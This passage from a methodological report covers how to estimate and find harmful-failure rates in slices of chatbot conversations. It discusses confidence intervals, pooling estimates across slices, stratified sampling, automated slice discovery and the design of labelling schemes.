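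(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.15, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The slice could be anywhere from about as risky as high-stakes conversations in general to seven times as risky.

Real studies have even smaller slices. Requests for summaries had the highest failure rate of any request type in the study by Ojewale and colleagues, at 33.3%, but that rate comes from two failures in six conversations and has an interval from 10% to 70%.

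Using many slices also makes false discoveries more likely. Three tasks, two levels of stakes, two situations and six age groups make 72 combinations. If 10,000 conversations and 100 harmful failures were spread evenly across them, each slice would have about 139 conversations and 1.4 failures on average. By chance alone, about four of the 72 would have at least four failures, nearly three times the average. A company that investigated the worst-looking slices would waste time on these, so it should check any surprising slice again with new conversations.

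### Borrowing information from similar slices

If the true failure rates of similar slices are related, researchers can use the large slices to improve estimates for the small ones. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) describes two extremes. Researchers can calculate each slice's rate separately, which gives erratic results for small slices, or predict it from related slices, which is steadier but may be biased. Pooling is a compromise between the two:

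estimate = w × slice's own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the slice's own rate, and σ² is the variance of the true rates around the predictions. Suppose the predicted rate is 5% and true rates typically differ from predictions by 3 percentage points. For three failures in 20 conversations, *w* is 0.12 and the estimate is 6.2%. For 300 failures in 2,000, *w* is 0.93 and the estimate is 14.3%, because the larger sample is good evidence that the slice is unusual.

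This formula works badly when a slice has no observed failures. If researchers calculate *d* from the slice's own rate, it is zero, so *w* is 1 and the estimate is 0%, however few conversations they have read. Harmful failures are rare enough for this to happen often. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model based on counts, which avoids the problem. In effect, it adds some imaginary conversations that fail at the predicted rate:

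estimate = (failures + predicted rate × m) / (conversations + m)

With a predicted rate of 5% and 50 imaginary conversations (*m* = 50), three failures in 20 real conversations give an estimate of 7.9%, and none in 20 gives 3.6%. A hierarchical model like this one uses data from related slices to set the predicted rate and its weight.

How much pooling helps depends on how good its predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task, using a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling every estimate towards a common average barely helped. Adding data on how difficult earlier models had found the questions cut the error to 6.1 points, and grouping the task types into a taxonomy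 cut it only to 5.9.

Kawano and colleagues also used 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 slices by model and conversation type. A language model's predicted ratings correlated only 0.40 with single ratings but 0.93 with the slices' average ratings. Pooling with these predictions and some conversation features cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of slices with the least precise estimates.

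A labeller that is too unreliable to judge a single conversation can therefore still be good at comparing slices, because random errors cancel out in an average. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so if a labeller misses wrong deadlines in nearly all legal letters, the legal slice will look safe however many letters it reads. User ratings have the same weakness, so this experiment doesn't show that the method would work for hidden harm.

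Pooling can also hide the kind of slice a safety team most wants to find. Both formulas give a reassuring estimate of less than 8% for the slice with three failures in 20, even if its true rate is 15%. The pooled estimate is a sensible figure for a report, but the team should still read more conversations from that slice.

### Choosing which conversations to read

Reading only the high-stakes slice finds many failures but provides no information about the other conversations. Reviewers can avoid this by sampling every slice, at different rates, and correcting for those rates afterwards. In the example, they could read 500 of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations and 500 of the 9,000 others, and would find about 25 harmful failures in the first group and three in the second. Since they read one in 2 of the first group and one in 18 of the second, they would multiply the counts by 2 and 18 to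 estimate the total.

This sample would find almost three times as many failures as a random sample of the same size, and its estimate of the total would be just as precise, with a standard error of about 30 failures for both. Pinterest uses a similar method to measure banned content, in which a classifier influences which items are sampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that a single sample can be broken down in many ways.

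Reviewers can also adjust the sample as they go. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on testing language models, proposes ending the tests on a group once its result is precise enough and shifting effort to groups whose results are still uncertain. A company looking for harm should also consider severity, because a rough estimate for drug doses is more useful than a precise one for birthday poems.

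These corrections work only if the company knows each conversation's chance of being selected, which it doesn't when reviewers read whatever users complain about. Kawano and colleagues simulated a similar mistake. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample, then treated the sample as random. Adding more data did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

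### Finding failing slices automatically

So far, people have chosen the categories in advance. Slice discovery instead uses an algorithm to look for groups of examples that a model tends to get wrong. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), the algorithm picks the most useful examples for people to label, so they don't have to label them all. In experiments on detecting toxic text, it needed as few as 2% of the labels to find these groups.

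*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for new questions that a model gets wrong, then clusters the errors. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation of 0.864), which *ProbeLLM* interprets as a sign of more varied failures. But the number of clusters is a doubtful measure of variety, since a clustering algorithm may form more clusters just because it has more errors to sort.

A fairer test checks whether a method can find high-failure groups that researchers already know about. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) does this with maths and exam questions. It uses the questions' existing labels to identify groups with high error rates, then tests whether language models and clustering methods can find the same patterns without those labels.

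In all three papers, errors can be identified because the examples have labels or the questions have known answers. Conversations usually have neither, so slice discovery can only show where the failures that the detector recognises cluster. If the detector approves letters with wrong deadlines, like the tenant's, the search will count them as successes and miss the pattern.

### From a slice to a remedy

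Labels for the type of failure can help show how to fix it, which isn't always clear from where the failure occurs. Potts and Sudhof suggest making the assistant's confidence match its accuracy to reduce confidence traps, checking that it still has the user's goal to prevent drift, and redesigning the interaction to break death spirals.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show why a company needs both kinds of label. One of them read 128 high-risk health conversations and found that 56 lacked a referral to a professional or played down an urgent problem, while 61 contained wrong or harmful advice. Missing referrals appeared in 61.3% of the Indian cases but only 19.4% of the Nigerian ones, where bad advice was the most common problem. Adding "see a doctor" to more answers would probably help more in India than in Nigeria. Each country had only about 30 cases, so these percentages are rough.

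### The four schemes compared

The table applies the five tests to the four schemes. "Measured" means a study of real conversations has reported relevant figures, though often for risk ratings instead of actual harm. "Inferred" means the judgement follows from how the labels work.

| Test | Task or purpose | Stakes | Situation | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates differ | Measured: a lot between kinds of health question | Inferred: a lot | Measured: potential for harm rises with vulnerability | Measured: mostly little, with one large gap |
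| Finds many failures | Measured: about twice as many as a random sample, in health | Inferred: many | Inferred: many, if users disclose their situation | Measured: about a third more than a random sample at best, for gender |
| Reliable labels | Measured: good for purpose, moderate for topic | Barely measured | Partly measured, on a lenient test | Inferred: good if users report them, poor if a model guesses |
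| Room for rare harms | Inferred: poor in broad categories | Inferred: good, except for private questions | Inferred: good, if users disclose | Inferred: poor |
| Suggests a remedy | Inferred: yes, what to test | Inferred: only where to take more care | Inferred: yes, such as a referral | Inferred: only that groups get unequal results |

Classifying by stakes looks like the best place to start, but that judgement is almost entirely inference. Shao and colleagues measured friction at different stakes levels, but nobody appears to have measured harmful failures that way. The lift of a high-stakes slice could be much lower than the 5 in the example, especially if the labeller puts questions about painkillers in the lowest tier.

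Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could test the classifications properly, using the 15,555 conversations they already have with labels for purpose, safety, age and gender. They could add labels for stakes and situation, have doctors check a sample of the safety ratings, and compare how many dangerous answers each scheme finds among the first 1,000 conversations. Outsiders can't easily do this because the published data include the labels but not the conversations.

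### One shared scheme or several crossed facets

The best argument for one simple scheme is that people can use it consistently. Its slices of conversations also stay large, researchers have fewer labels to check, and different companies can compare their results. Shelby and colleagues warn that if categories are generated from one set of logs, researchers may have to develop them again for each new dataset. They also argue that a common set of categories would help organisations apply the same policies across products.

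Consistency helps little if the shared categories don't separate safe conversations from dangerous ones. Every company could use the three task categories in the example, get comparable results, and still be barely better at finding harmful failures than if it sampled at random. Shelby and colleagues intend their scheme only as a base for other layers.

The argument for crossing facets is that a danger may come from their combination. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a paper on the safety of models that process images and text, argues that risk to a user depends on how personal attributes interact with the setting. The fitness results support this. Exercise advice looked fairly safe until Gemini had information about the users' health, so a label for fitness alone would have missed much of the risk.

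Combining facets leaves fewer conversations in each group and also compounds labeling errors. If three labels are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for only 73% of conversations. Published data may also lack the detail needed to combine facets. Shao and colleagues received counts for pairs of labels, so they can't tell how many legal conversations were high-stakes and ended with the user accepting the output unchanged, as the tenant's did.

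A company doesn't have to combine all its labels. In the example, it could divide only the high-stakes conversations by distress, which gives three slices instead of 72. It could add a task label later, when an engineer needs to know what to test. It could also leave age and gender out of everyday monitoring, but the gap in Nigeria is a good reason to check for differences occasionally with volunteers who report these details themselves.

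With 1,000 reviews, the company could read all 200 high-stakes conversations with signs of distress, 400 of the other 800 high-stakes ones, and 400 of the remaining 9,000. It would find about 42 harmful failures, compared with 50 if it read all 1,000 high-stakes conversations instead. It would find only about two of the 42 in the last group, but without reading some of those conversations it would have no way to estimate how many failures all 9,000 contain, which is 50.
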